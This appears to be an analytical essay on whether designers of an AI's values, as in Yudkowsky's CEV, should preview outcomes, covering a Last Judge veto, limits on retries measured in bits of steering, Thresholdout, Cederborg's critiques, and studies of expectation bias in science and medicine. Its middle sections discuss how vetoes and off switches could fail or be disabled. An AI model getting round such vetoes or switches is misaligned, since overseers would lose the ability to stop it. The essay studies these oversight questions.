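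The designers could also agree in advance to react only to a short list of outcomes, such as the death of everyone on Earth. Suppose half of defective procedures would lead to something on the list, but only 1 percent of sound ones would. Seeing such an outcome would raise the chance of a defect from 10 percent to about 85 percent. The designers would miss the other half of the defective procedures, but they wouldn't have to decide whether their dislike of a strange new custom was a moral insight or a prejudice.

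### Harm that nobody intended

Judges have considered whether people who draw electoral districts should be kept from seeing the results. In *Gaffney v. Cummings* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a plan for Connecticut's legislature. A board of three judges had drawn the plan after the state's politicians, and then a bipartisan commission, failed to agree on one. The board used votes from the previous three statewide elections to draw nearly every line so that each party's share of seats would roughly match its share of the vote. Opponents called this a gigantic gerrymander, meaning a map drawn to favour one side.

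The Court upheld the plan. It said that drawing districts from census figures alone, ignoring politics, was a "politically mindless approach" that could still produce grossly gerrymandered districts, intentionally or not.

In a simple example, nine towns of equal size form a three-by-three grid. Everyone in the three western towns votes Blue, and everyone else votes Red. A mapmaker who doesn't know how the towns vote has to create three districts, and she makes each row a district because the main roads run from east to west. Each district contains one Blue town and two Red ones, so Red wins all three seats and the third of voters who chose Blue win none. If she had made each column a district, Blue would have won one seat and Red two. Both maps have equal populations and tidy borders, so she can't tell without the voting figures that they would produce different results.

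People who build algorithms can make a similar mistake when they try to make a system fair by withholding race, sex or another sensitive trait from it, an approach known in machine learning as *fairness through unawareness*. Other information often correlates with the withheld trait, as past spending did with race in the medical algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were. To find that kind of problem, someone has to compare patients by race, so they need the information that the algorithm lacks.

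These examples count against a rule that nobody may see the results, but they don't show that the designers should see them. The mapmaker could hand her map to an auditor who has the voting figures and tells her only that it fails. The researchers who build a medical algorithm can leave the comparison by race to someone else. Connecticut's board also had a plain standard to check its map against, which value designers often lack. It could compare each party's seats with its votes. Without one, a mapmaker who studies the voting figures can easily talk herself into the map that suits her party.

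### Who answers for the result

The Court also objected that the political effect of a mindlessly drawn map would almost certainly come out before anyone adopted it, and that the results would then be "both known and, if not changed, intended". Officials who can see what a map will do and could still change it are responsible for its effects.

Blinded designers could avoid this by committing before they see the results. But they would still have chosen to make the result impossible for anyone to change, and many people think nobody should make that choice about a powerful AI.

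Political and industry leaders made similar points in late 2026. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said on November 30 that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four safeguards he wants other countries to agree on. The first is AI that does what we want, where "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". Britain's AI Security Institute had found that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

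A few days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had denied wanting people to surrender their free will to AI. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", as Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. These leaders were talking about whether AI should govern people, not about blinding. But someone who accepts what they said could hardly agree to an irreversible commitment to a result that no human has seen.

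Yudkowsky thought that under CEV humanity would stay in charge and never turn "its destiny over to an external god". If people would be horrified by a rule after thinking it over, the AI should predict this and change the rule before they suffered under it.

However, correctly predicting that people would agree is different from having their agreement, and Yudkowsky made this distinction himself for ordinary life. He wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's deeper wishes while Fred protests. He thought different precautions applied to an AI, partly because people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and like to interfere. But before designers rely on that exception, they need some evidence that their AI extrapolates better than a politician does, and they can't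 get all of it by reading the code.

Arbital describes a case in which the procedure works perfectly and the designers may still have a duty to refuse. Suppose that 90 percent of people, however long they thought about it, would approve of creating artificial people and hurting them. The designers couldn't justify going ahead by saying it was fair to everyone, because it would be grossly unfair to the victims. Yudkowsky answers those who fear that most people are rotten by asking what they are comparing people with. The better standard must have come from a human mind, so a good extrapolation should be able to find it there. That is a reason for hope, but it doesn't guarantee that the standard would win.

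Requiring human control doesn't settle when designers should see the results. A team could preview a result, approve it and launch an AI that nobody could ever stop, which would still fail Burnham's condition. Another team could commit blind to a specification for one year, with a government able to switch the system off, and people would keep a good deal of control. Anthropic expects some of its current thinking in Claude's constitution to look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong in retrospect", in a passage that thezvi quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. Designers who expect to make such mistakes need a way to change course later, whether or not they saw the results beforehand.

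It also matters which humans are in control. Burnham wants elected governments to shape the future of AI, and Amodei appealed to democratic processes. Neither principle gives a company's designers the right to look at what humanity would choose and keep adjusting the procedure until they like the answer. A legislature or a citizens' panel could look at the results on the public's behalf, though its members would have their own preferences too.

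## The case for a limited look: one veto, few tries

Anyone who looks at the results on the public's behalf may want to change them. Yudkowsky suggested letting one person look while giving them almost no power to alter the results. The programmers would appoint a *Last Judge*, someone tolerant and broad-minded. Before acting, the AI would work out where humanity's extrapolated wishes lead. The judge would look at the outcome and return a 1 to let the AI go ahead or a 0 to stop it.

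The programmers never see the outcome. In the version Arbital describes, if the judge answers 0, they learn only that the judge said no. In Arbital's example, the judge is a volunteer in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so the judge can't explain the decision afterwards. This seems a bad design even with a willing volunteer, because it gives the judge a strong reason to say yes. Isolating the judge for a few years would be kinder and probably safer. Clinical trials use a much gentler version, in which an outside committee sees the results early and can stop the trial.

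Because the judge explains nothing, a 0 is nearly useless for debugging. The programmers get a 0 if the preview shows a world full of paperclips, but also if it shows a good future without private property and the judge finds that intolerable. They don't know which happened, or which part of the procedure to check.

Yudkowsky gave programmers one rule: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He thought anyone who tinkered with a running CEV would be taking over the world. But nobody has to build something they want no part in, so the programmers can shut the AI down themselves, put the decision to a team vote or leave it to a Last Judge. He thought a "no" would leave humanity no worse off than before the project, but that is only true if nobody else is about to launch something worse.

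Yudkowsky gave the same answer to a libertarian correspondent who feared that a majority's extrapolated wishes might override a minority's rights. He refused to write a bill of rights into the procedure because he expected to get at least three rights out of ten wrong, and he would allow at most a judge with an off switch.

Using the switch well could be very hard. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the judge sees grieving parents whose infants have become something other than human, along with scholarly philosophical arguments for why this was right. The judge has to decide whether to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky didn't expect CEV to lead to this outcome, but he doubted that he could get ten questions of this kind right.

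### Three tries

If the judge says no, the programmers could try something else. Yudkowsky's suggestions included extrapolating an idealised generic human, perhaps with a push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. He would call it gerrymandering if the programmers searched such options for one that suited them. But he would allow them at least three tries, which he equated to 1.6 bits of influence over the future.

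*Bits of steering* are the base-2 logarithm of the number of equally likely results someone can choose from. Choosing between two results takes one bit, choosing among three takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, and choosing among sixteen takes four. Yudkowsky said that programmers should be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen options, and that even one failure should make them rethink their whole strategy before trying again. He wrote of programmers who needed more than three tries, "I don't care if you save the human species, you're still incompetent." He conceded that carrying on might be better than letting humanity perish.

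Arbital gives another reason to stop early. If a project needs a dozen tries, something is badly wrong with how it comes up with answers, and the version that finally passes will probably be the first whose remaining flaws are all hidden.

Suppose half of all teams are careful and produce sound designs 80 percent of the time, while the other half are careless and do so 5 percent of the time. The judge passes every sound design and catches four out of five flawed ones. If a team passes on its first try, its design has a 79 percent chance of being sound. If it passes on its third try without having changed its methods, the chance is only 31 percent, because a careful team would probably have passed sooner. If it passes on its twelfth, the team is almost certainly careless and the chance is 21 percent, even though the judge is as accurate as before.

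### How much steering a look allows

Suppose the designers can see several results and choose the one they like best. They score each result by their own preferences, and the scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If they took the first result, their expected score would be 0. The table shows the expected score for the best of several results. The last two columns allow for results that resemble one another.

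| Results to choose from | Bits | Independent results | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.79 |

A score of 0.85 beats about 80 percent of results, and a score of 1.77 beats about 96 percent. The first few looks matter most. Going from one result to three raises the designers' score by 0.85, while going from 16 to 100 raises it by only 0.74.

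The results would probably be correlated, since different versions of CEV would start from the same billions of people. If every pair of results has correlation ρ, each score is the sum of a part that all the results share and a part of its own:

score = √ρ × shared part + √(1 − ρ) × own part

Both parts are standard normal. The shared part is the same whichever result the designers choose, so they can gain only from the other part. Their expected gain is therefore √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent results, which is less than a third at a correlation of 0.9.

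Correlation also makes retries less useful for fixing disasters. If the first version ends in paperclips because of a mistake all the versions share, the second and third probably will too.

With unlimited retries, a judge who can only say yes or no can steer the outcome as much as a designer who compares results side by side. Suppose the judge likes only one result in 16 and rejects the rest, which amounts to 4 bits of steering. The team would need 16 tries on average to get a result accepted. Accepted results would score 1.97 on average, slightly better than choosing the best of 16.

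With only three tries, the same judge would find an acceptable result just 18 percent of the time, and otherwise the team would have to stop. A judge who rejects only the worst tenth of results steers much less, about 0.15 bits, however many tries the team gets. This steering may also benefit everyone if the worst tenth consists of worlds in which everybody dies.

Limiting the number of tries also limits what a biased team can gain from the judge's answers. Suppose each design the team might submit has at most a 5 percent chance of producing the future its members secretly want. Three tries can raise that chance to at most 15 percent, even if the team revises cleverly after each rejection. Sixteen tries could raise it to 80 percent. But the limit doesn't stop a team from writing its preferences into the first design, which would then have far more than a 5 percent chance.

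### Searching for a coherent answer

A version of CEV could also fail because people's extrapolated wishes don't agree on anything. Yudkowsky thought the programmers could then try other plausible definitions of what humanity wants, on five conditions:

1. The search looks only for coherence.
2. It covers only a few candidates.
3. It accepts an answer that is coherent enough, without hunting for the most coherent one.
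4. The procedure doesn't force agreement where none exists.
5. A Last Judge looks at the answer and checks that it makes sense.

He gave an example of a search he would accept, in which the AI varies how far it extrapolates people's wishes and tries two orders for the steps of the calculation. If the wishes don't cohere in any of these versions, the AI gives up, because humanity doesn't seem to want anything in that sense.

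If this search covered five distances and two orders, it would produce ten candidates. Designers who saw all ten results and chose their favourite would exert 3.3 bits of steering. Under Yudkowsky's first condition, they can't choose this way, because a program can test for coherence without showing anyone what people agree on.

The third condition matters because the most coherent answer could be a bad one. If the AI extrapolated people so far that they all became alike, they would agree on everything, but their agreement would reveal little about what people alive today want.

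Designers could still influence the search by choosing the candidates and their order. A designer who expects everyone to accept her religion after enough education could include only long extrapolations, or put them first so that the search stops there. So designers would need to settle the list and its order before anyone runs the search, and someone who doesn't share their expectations should check it.

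### A vote for the people who built it

Arbital proposes another kind of veto for its case in which most people would approve of hurting artificial people. If the AI's builders look at the result themselves, they face the temptation that CEV was meant to avoid, so their extrapolated selves look instead:

1. The AI extrapolates the wishes of everyone on Earth.
2. It then extrapolates the wishes of those who contributed to the project, giving more weight to those who contributed more. They may vote the first result up or down but can't amend it.
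3. If they vote it up, the AI carries it out.
4. If they vote it down, the AI extrapolates everyone again. This time it leaves out those parts of people's extrapolated decision-making that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power.
5. The contributors vote on this fallback. If they vote it down too, the AI shuts down safely.

For the veto to work, the AI has to ignore some strategic thinking. It extrapolates everyone as though nobody would check the result, so the threat of a veto can't influence what they want. It also limits the contributors to deciding whether the result is too horrible to allow, so they can't reject an acceptable result just because they prefer the fallback.

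The process has three possible endings, so the contributors can steer the outcome by at most 1.6 bits, the same limit as with Yudkowsky's three tries. But they get a veto that nobody else has, and a billionaire who paid for half the project could have a large share of it. This fits badly with Yudkowsky's view that programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. Arbital's defence is that contributors need not let others use their work against them. If they would regret having built the AI, "fairness doesn't oblige us to run it". People who would ignore everyone else's wishes also have little reason to complain if the fallback ignores theirs.

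No living person needs to see the result, which prevents the Greeks' kind of meddling. The contributors' extrapolated selves would also know more than the contributors, so they should be less likely to mistake moral progress for a disaster. But the AI uses the same method to extrapolate the contributors and everyone else. If a bug turns everyone's wishes into a wish for paperclips, it may well do the same to the contributors' wishes, and their extrapolated selves would vote yes.

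### Asking hidden data many questions

Statisticians have studied how much someone can learn from hidden data before the answers start to distort their work. An analyst often splits her data in half, explores one half (the training set) and uses the other (the *holdout*) to check what she finds. Her first check is reliable because she chose what to test without seeing the holdout. But if she uses the result to decide what to test next, she can fit her analysis to chance patterns in the holdout too.

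Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this with random data in *The reusable holdout*. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 records, with 10,000 random attributes per record and a random label, so no classifier could really be right more than 50 percent of the time. The simulated analyst picked 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier that appeared to be right 63 percent of the time, even on the holdout.

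The researchers' remedy is Thresholdout, a program that controls the analyst's access to the holdout. She submits something she wants to check, such as her classifier's accuracy, and the program computes it on both halves of the data. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, about 4 percentage points in the experiment, it returns the training-set figure. She already had that figure, so she learns only that it held up. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

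Thresholdout also adds noise to the threshold, so changing any single record in the holdout makes little difference to the probability of any answer. This property is called differential privacy. The analyst can learn about the data as a whole but hardly anything about particular records, so she can't fit her work to their quirks. With a large enough holdout, she can ask an enormous number of questions, provided that few of her findings fail on the holdout. In the experiment, Thresholdout gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy. When the researchers made 20 of the attributes informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

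Another program by the same group, SparseValidate, is more like a Last Judge. It gives exact yes-or-no answers but limits both the number of questions and the number of failed checks. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) explains why this works. If the answers total k bits, the analyst can receive at most 2ᵏ different sets of answers, so seeing them can make a misleading finding at most 2ᵏ times as likely. A hundred unrestricted yes-or-no answers total 100 bits. If at most two of the hundred can be failures, there are only 5,051 possible sets of answers, or about 12.3 bits.

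A project could budget access to its hidden results in the same way. The custodian could answer a few questions that the team wrote in advance, such as whether everyone dies, and stop after a fixed number of failures. The answers would tell the programmers more than a single 0 does, and anyone could calculate an upper limit on how much the programmers could use them to steer the results. The same calculation works for any kind of hidden data.

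However, statisticians can safely leak many more bits than value designers can. With 10,000 random records, the chance that a particular average is off by more than 4 percentage points is less than one in 39 trillion. Multiplying that chance by 5,051 still gives less than one in 7 billion. But if a biased team starts with a 5 percent chance of getting the future it wants, multiplying by 5,051 leaves no protection. The team would have to keep the leak closer to Yudkowsky's 1.6 bits.

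Thresholdout itself would transfer even less well. Its guarantees apply to averages over many independent random records, but humanity has only one future. Its noise could also be disastrous, because if the custodian reversed 5 percent of the judge's answers at random, one in 20 paperclip worlds would get through. The custodian could safely change an occasional "yes" to "no" so that each "no" revealed less, but the project would lose some good results.

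A holdout also wouldn't have stopped the polling team from steering. Suppose the team had written its rule using 500 of its respondents and checked it on the other 500. About 30 percent of each half would have been devout, so the rule would have selected the day of rest in both halves, and the cap would have removed it from both. Thresholdout would have detected no problem, because it protects against chance patterns in the data, and the team was responding to a real pattern.

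### When the veto fails

Thomas Cederborg's *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* is the most detailed criticism of relying on a Last Judge. He mostly has in mind an extrapolated person with an off switch, as in the contributors' vote, but several of his objections also apply to a living judge.

The simplest problem is that the switch might fail when someone needs it. If the team launched only because it trusted the switch, having the switch will have led to the disaster. Reckless people might also remove it because they are sure their goal for the AI is the right one. The people who decide whether to launch may not be the careful ones who worked out how to give an AI a goal.

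Sensible people might also disable the veto. Suppose it keeps rejecting a team's designs while a rival is close to launching an AI that everyone knows would be terrible. The team might reasonably suspect a malfunction. If the team starts out 90 percent sure that the veto works, and a working veto would reject half of its designs, then after three rejections it should think there is a 47 percent chance that the veto is broken and rejects everything. Under that much pressure, the team might launch anyway.

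The team could reduce this risk by first testing the judge with invented futures, some plainly good and some plainly terrible, without revealing which preview is the real one. A judge who rejects the good ones or passes the terrible ones fails the test. Testing wouldn't remove the pressure from the rival. To do that, the rivals would need to agree beforehand on what happens after a third veto, and they may not keep the agreement.

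Cederborg also worries that a veto could create false confidence. He compares it to a seatbelt, which is dangerous for a driver who believes it makes crashes harmless. He also compares it to brakes, which could let a driver avoid every crash and arrive somewhere much worse. In the same way, a veto could keep catching botched designs until the team succeeds in building an AI with a terrible goal. Yudkowsky's limit on tries partly addresses this, since a team that keeps producing botched designs has to stop.

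His hardest objection is that the veto could rest on the same mistake as the procedure it checks. In his example, a team wants to give the veto to an extrapolated version of a man called Steve, but it misunderstands what a human mind is and extrapolates something that only resembles Steve in some ways. This being is clever enough to work out that it doesn't come from a human. That makes it very uncomfortable about overruling a project that humans began, so it approves an AI that it would otherwise have rejected. The real Steve wouldn't have had that scruple, but he, like the team, hasn't noticed the mistake. The AI has no reason to object, because its goal comes from the mistaken definitions.

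The designers could make this worse by requiring the extrapolated person to approve of the procedure that produced him. Cederborg imagines a possible result called Dave, who approves of a procedure only if it produces Dave. Dave would pass this check, while someone who understood what was wrong with the procedure would fail. If the AI's goal has the same flaw, the check will have excluded the people who would have vetoed it.

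The best reply is to give the last look to a living person, as Yudkowsky proposed. Her wishes don't depend on the extrapolation procedure, so a mistake in it can't change them. The project could still use the contributors' vote and have her look afterwards. But she might recoil from moral progress or miss a subtle flaw.

The person with the veto might catch a mistake like the one Cederborg found in a version of CEV. In this version, representatives of everyone's extrapolated wishes negotiate, and if they can't agree, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. Suppose 1 percent of people want to create a hell for everyone else that is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Even if every other dictator would create a heaven worth 1 to everybody, the expected value of failing to agree is 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01 for the majority. That is worse than getting nothing, so the 1 percent can demand everything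 in return for doing no harm.

People read the proposal for years without noticing the flaw. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to Arbital's article agreeing that the flaw was more than enough reason to reject the random dictator. He wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. A judge who saw a preview in which 1 percent of people controlled everything would probably have noticed the problem at once.

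Cederborg objects to the idea that having a veto makes it less urgent to work out what goal an AI should have, not to the veto itself. His later post *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* reports a more sweeping response from a commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, who argued that nobody should ever create a powerful AI that acts on its own authority. Cederborg answered that somebody might build one anyway, and that finding the flaws in its proposed goal beforehand would make some very bad outcomes less likely.

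## How strongly expectations bend the work of researchers

Whether designers should look at their results depends partly on how much people skew their work towards the answer they want. If this bias is small, blinding has large drawbacks and little benefit. Nobody has measured the bias in people who write an AI's values, but physicists, doctors, psychologists and forensic scientists have looked for it in their fields.

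Researchers' expectations can affect their results by leading them to stop checking too early, choose the method that gives the answer they like, misread ambiguous evidence, or influence the person or animal they are studying.

### Stopping when the answer looks right

Particle physicists usually finish an analysis by comparing their result with accepted theory and earlier experiments. If it disagrees, they look for a bug and will probably find one. According to Barlow, in *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*, they often keep looking for bugs and fixing them until the agreement is acceptable. They are wrong to stop when the answer looks right rather than when they honestly believe they have dealt with every substantial error.

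In an invented example, the true value of some quantity is 110, but everyone believes it is 100. A physicist's analysis contains four bugs. Two raise her result by 8 and 6, and the other two lower it by 5 and 9, so they cancel out and she gets 110. This seems too high, so she looks for bugs, then finds and fixes the one that added 8. Her result is now 102, close enough to 100 for her to publish. If she had first fixed the bug that subtracted 9, her result would have risen to 119 and she would have kept looking. She fixed a real bug and ended up further from the truth, much as the polling team did when it capped its scores.

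Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas may have let their expectations bias a measurement in 1915. They were measuring g, a number that relates magnetism to the rotation of electrons. They expected 1 and got 1.02, with an uncertainty of 0.10, but the correct value is about 2. The historian Peter Galison speculates that they fixed the errors that made g too high and left the ones that made it too low. Jeng recounts in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* that Barnett, an American scientist, had independently measured 2.0 and 2.3. After hearing about Einstein's result, Barnett repeated his experiments and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4.

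People retell such cases because they are striking, so they don't show how common the problem is. Physicists have also looked for patterns across many measurements of the same quantity. They use a statistic called chi-squared, which compares the measurements' actual scatter with the scatter expected from their stated uncertainties. Chi-squared should roughly equal the number of *degrees of freedom*, which for a simple average is one less than the number of measurements.

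Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* gives an example of measurements that agree suspiciously well. Measurements of the ratio between the lifetimes of B mesons, which are short-lived particles, had a chi-squared of 4.5 for 13 degrees of freedom. Chance would produce a value that low only 1.5 percent of the time. Perhaps each team kept adjusting its analysis until it agreed with the others, but the teams may instead have overstated their uncertainties. If every stated uncertainty was 70 percent too large, the correct ones would bring chi-squared up to 13. Barlow complains that physicists often guess an uncertainty, inflate it to be safe and call it "conservative". Anyone who checks dozens of averages should also expect to find one where the measurements agree this closely by chance.

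Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, mention a fit to solar neutrino data as another possible case, with a chi-squared of 70.2 for 81 degrees of freedom. This is much weaker evidence, since chance would produce a value that low about one time in five.

Klein and Roodman ran their own test on the history of four quantities, including the lifetime of the neutron. They compared each measurement with the average that physicists accepted at the time, and chi-squared was 131.2 for 83 degrees of freedom. Against the modern averages, it was 249.7. The measurements were therefore closer to what physicists already believed than to the values accepted today. Klein and Roodman say that the effect is not striking and that they hand-picked the quantities. Physicists who used the same technique would also have shared its errors, which would make their results cluster even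 if expectations had not biased them.

Jeng describes a more convincing comparison, by Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff. For most of the physical constants they examined, the measurements varied more than the stated uncertainties allowed, so the physicists had been overconfident. The exception was a ratio between two versions of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, which should be exactly 1 if all the equipment is calibrated properly. Those measurements clustered so tightly around 1 that the odds against it were 200 to 1. Excessive caution is an unlikely explanation, since physicists understated their uncertainties for the other constants. They seem to have clustered around 1 because they knew that was the answer they were supposed to get.

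### The electron's charge after Millikan

The most famous story about this kind of bias is probably wrong. Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge in the 1910s by watching oil drops fall, and got a value slightly too low because he had the wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Richard Feynman said that later values rose only a little at a time because physicists looked harder for errors when their number was well above Millikan's than when it was close to his.

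The published values of the electron's charge don't creep up as Feynman described. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) lists the ones its compiler could find. In units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, Millikan's value was 1.592 and the modern one is 1.602. By 1931 an X-ray measurement had already reached 1.603. Two oil-drop papers from 1936 gave 1.585 and 1.607, on either side of the modern value. Only a 1928 X-ray measurement of 1.5924 fits Feynman's account well. It agreed with Millikan's value and fell below the modern one by about four times its stated uncertainty.

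DavePhD, a contributor to the question-and-answer site Skeptics Stack Exchange, quotes a 1935 survey in which a physicist openly discussed two values for the electron's charge, Millikan's and one from X-rays, that differed by more than 7 parts in 1,000. Physicists then traced the discrepancy to the viscosity of air. Some of them may still have thrown away high results before publishing, which wouldn't show up in a list of published values. But Feynman gave no source for his story that they did, and it is poor evidence for how large the bias is.

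### Choosing among reasonable methods

A physicist looking for a new particle has to decide which recorded events to keep. *Blind Analyses* (Oser, 2010) describes an invented student, Igor, who has about 2,500 events with ten measured quantities for each. Simulations show that he should discard events that score above roughly 0.9 on any of the ten, but not whether a cut-off of 0.88 or 0.92 would be better. For each quantity, he picks the cut-off in that range that makes the particle stand out most.

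Oser tests this procedure on 1,000 fake data sets that contain no particle. Without tuning, about 0.2 percent of them would produce a "three-sigma" result, which physicists would take as an interesting hint of a discovery. With Igor's tuning, 4.5 percent did. Igor could defend every cut-off he chose, but together they made a false alarm about 20 times as likely.

Something similar happened with a real particle, the A2 meson. Physicists reported in the 1960s that measurements of its mass showed two peaks instead of one, and theorists tried to explain why. But the experimenters had been discarding whole runs in which the split did not appear, and their detector was so complicated that they could always find something wrong with a run they disliked.

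The physicist William Fairbank and his collaborators may have steered a long calculation in the same way. They were looking for free quarks, which should carry a third of an electron's charge, and three of their measurements came out at −0.343, 0.001 and +0.328. Critics suggested that the team might be unconsciously biased, so the researchers repeated the calculation with the answer hidden. This time they got +0.189 and +0.253, which fit no major theory.

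Reasonable choices in analysis can also change a result a lot when nobody is aiming for a particular answer. Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same records of football matches and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Their estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players (an odds ratio of 0.89) to nearly triple the odds (2.93).

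The analysts' prior beliefs did not explain these differences. The experiment therefore shows how much room analysts have to steer their results, but not that any of them did so. A person who could see all 29 answers could pick one to suit almost any opinion and defend the method behind it.

Signs of steering did appear in another project, on a more political subject. Dozens of teams used the same data to estimate whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. The project's organisers concluded in 2022 that the researchers' beliefs explained very little of the variation in their answers. George Borjas and Nate Breznau (2024) then looked again at 71 of the teams. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find more positive effects on support for welfare, and teams that opposed it more negative ones. Fellow participants also gave lower marks to the methods of teams with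 strong views on either side.

Both conclusions could be correct, because beliefs can shift the average answer while most of the variation comes from other choices. The teams' opinions were not randomly assigned, so researchers with different politics may also have had different training. Even so, the teams' situation is close to that of value designers, who have strong views and many defensible ways to do a calculation.

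### Reading ambiguous evidence

People can also see what they expect to see. Between 1903 and 1906, about 100 French scientists and doctors published roughly 300 papers on N-rays, which they detected as faint lines on white surfaces in dark rooms. N-rays do not exist, but anyone who stares at a white surface in the dark for long enough will start to see lines.

Even when an observation is clear, people make mistakes in writing it down. Jeng describes a 1978 review in which the psychologist Robert Rosenthal compared records kept by more than 300 human observers with those made by machines. The review covered 21 studies and about 140,000 observations. About two-thirds of the observers' mistakes favoured their hypothesis, compared with the half expected if the mistakes had been neutral. This figure doesn't measure how much the mistakes changed the studies' conclusions, and the effect would have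 been small if mistakes were rare.

Fingerprint examiners often have to make difficult judgements from smudged and partial prints. Itiel Dror and David Charlton (2006) gave six experienced examiners pairs of prints that the same examiners had judged years earlier in real cases. In half of the 48 trials, the researchers added misleading context, such as a claim that the suspect had confessed or had been in police custody at the time of the crime. The examiners reversed four of their 24 earlier decisions when they had this context, and two of 24 when they didn't.

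Chance could easily explain a difference that small. There is stronger evidence that experts sometimes contradict themselves on the same prints. In a larger experiment, Hall and Player (2008) gave 70 examiners in London a poor-quality print, telling some that it came from a forgery and others that it came from a murder. The seriousness of the crime had no clear effect on their decisions. But unlike a confession, the type of crime doesn't suggest whether the prints match.

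Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko (2019) reviewed 29 studies of bias across forensic science. Information about the suspect or the crime influenced analysts' conclusions in nine of the 11 studies that tested it, and knowing a previous examiner's decision influenced them in all four that tested it. These counts don't show how large the effects were, and journals may be less willing to publish studies that found none. Still, the review seems to support Dror and Charlton's general point better than their own small experiment could.

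### Two kinds of comparison in medicine

Medicine has the best data on this, because researchers have run so many trials. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, looked for trials in which two sets of assessors had judged the same outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. One set knew which treatment each patient had received and the other did not. They found usable results from 21 such trials, with 4,391 patients. To guard against their own expectations too, they rated the trials' weaknesses using copies with the relevant results blanked out.

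On average, the assessors who knew who had been treated exaggerated the odds ratio by 36 percent. In a trial where 100 patients receive a new treatment and 100 don't, blinded assessors might judge that 40 of the treated patients and 50 of the others failed to recover. If unblinded assessors agreed about the untreated group but exaggerated the odds ratio by 36 percent, they would report only about 30 failures in the treated group. The treatment would appear to help 20 patients in 100 instead of 10.

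In a typical trial, reclassifying just 3 percent of the patients would have removed the bias. The unblinded assessors were optimistic about both groups, but especially about patients on the experimental treatment. They recorded 35 percent fewer failures than the blinded assessors in that group and 18 percent fewer in the control group.

Assessors who rate patients on a scale show a similar bias. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that, in comparisons of this kind, unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit of treatment by 0.23 standard deviations. That is about as large as what is commonly considered a small treatment effect, 0.2 standard deviations.

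A much larger study later found no evidence that blinding changed the estimated treatment effects. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), known as MetaBLIND, analysed 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses, which combine trials on the same question. Within each meta-analysis, it compared the trials that used blinding with those that did not. The team, which included Hróbjartsson, wrote that it had not expected the result.

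In the table, a ratio of 1 means that blinding made no difference on average, and a ratio below 1 means that unblinded trials reported larger benefits.

| Who was or wasn't blinded | Comparison | Trials | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors (Hróbjartsson and colleagues) | Same patients | 21 | 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.96 |
| Assessors (Moustgaard and colleagues) | Different trials | 397 | 1.01 | 0.86 to 1.18 |
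| Patients reporting their own outcomes (Moustgaard and colleagues) | Different trials | 132 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 1.34 |
| Staff whose decisions were the outcome (Moustgaard and colleagues) | Different trials | 173 | 1.01 | 0.84 to 1.19 |

One possible explanation is that the unblinded trials in MetaBLIND admitted a wider range of patients and did less to make sure people took the treatment. Such trials tend to find smaller benefits, which could have hidden the exaggeration by unblinded assessors. Hróbjartsson and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing blinded and unblinded judgements of the same patients.

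Assessors in some "blinded" trials may also have worked out who was receiving which treatment. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* reviewed 52 trials. All 18 that relied on assessors' ratings reported blinding the assessors, but five didn't explain how they kept them blind. If blinding often fails, the results of blinded and unblinded trials will look more alike than they should.

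The choice of trials may also have skewed the results. MetaBLIND could include only topics on which some researchers blind and others don't, so it left out any field where the danger is so obvious that everyone blinds. Its estimate may therefore be too low. Hróbjartsson and colleagues' 36 percent may be too high for medicine in general. Few trials use both blinded and unblinded assessors, and the organisers may have chosen to use both because they already suspected a problem.

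Later reviews have not settled the matter. *The impact of blinding on trial results* rated the evidence that unblinded assessors exaggerate benefits as low certainty when it came from comparisons between trials and moderate certainty when it came from comparisons within the same trial. *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* supports the claim of exaggeration, as its title indicates. But *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 trials and found that blinding assessors made no difference to the harms reported, although odds ratios for harm were about a third lower in trials where patients or their carers knew the treatment.

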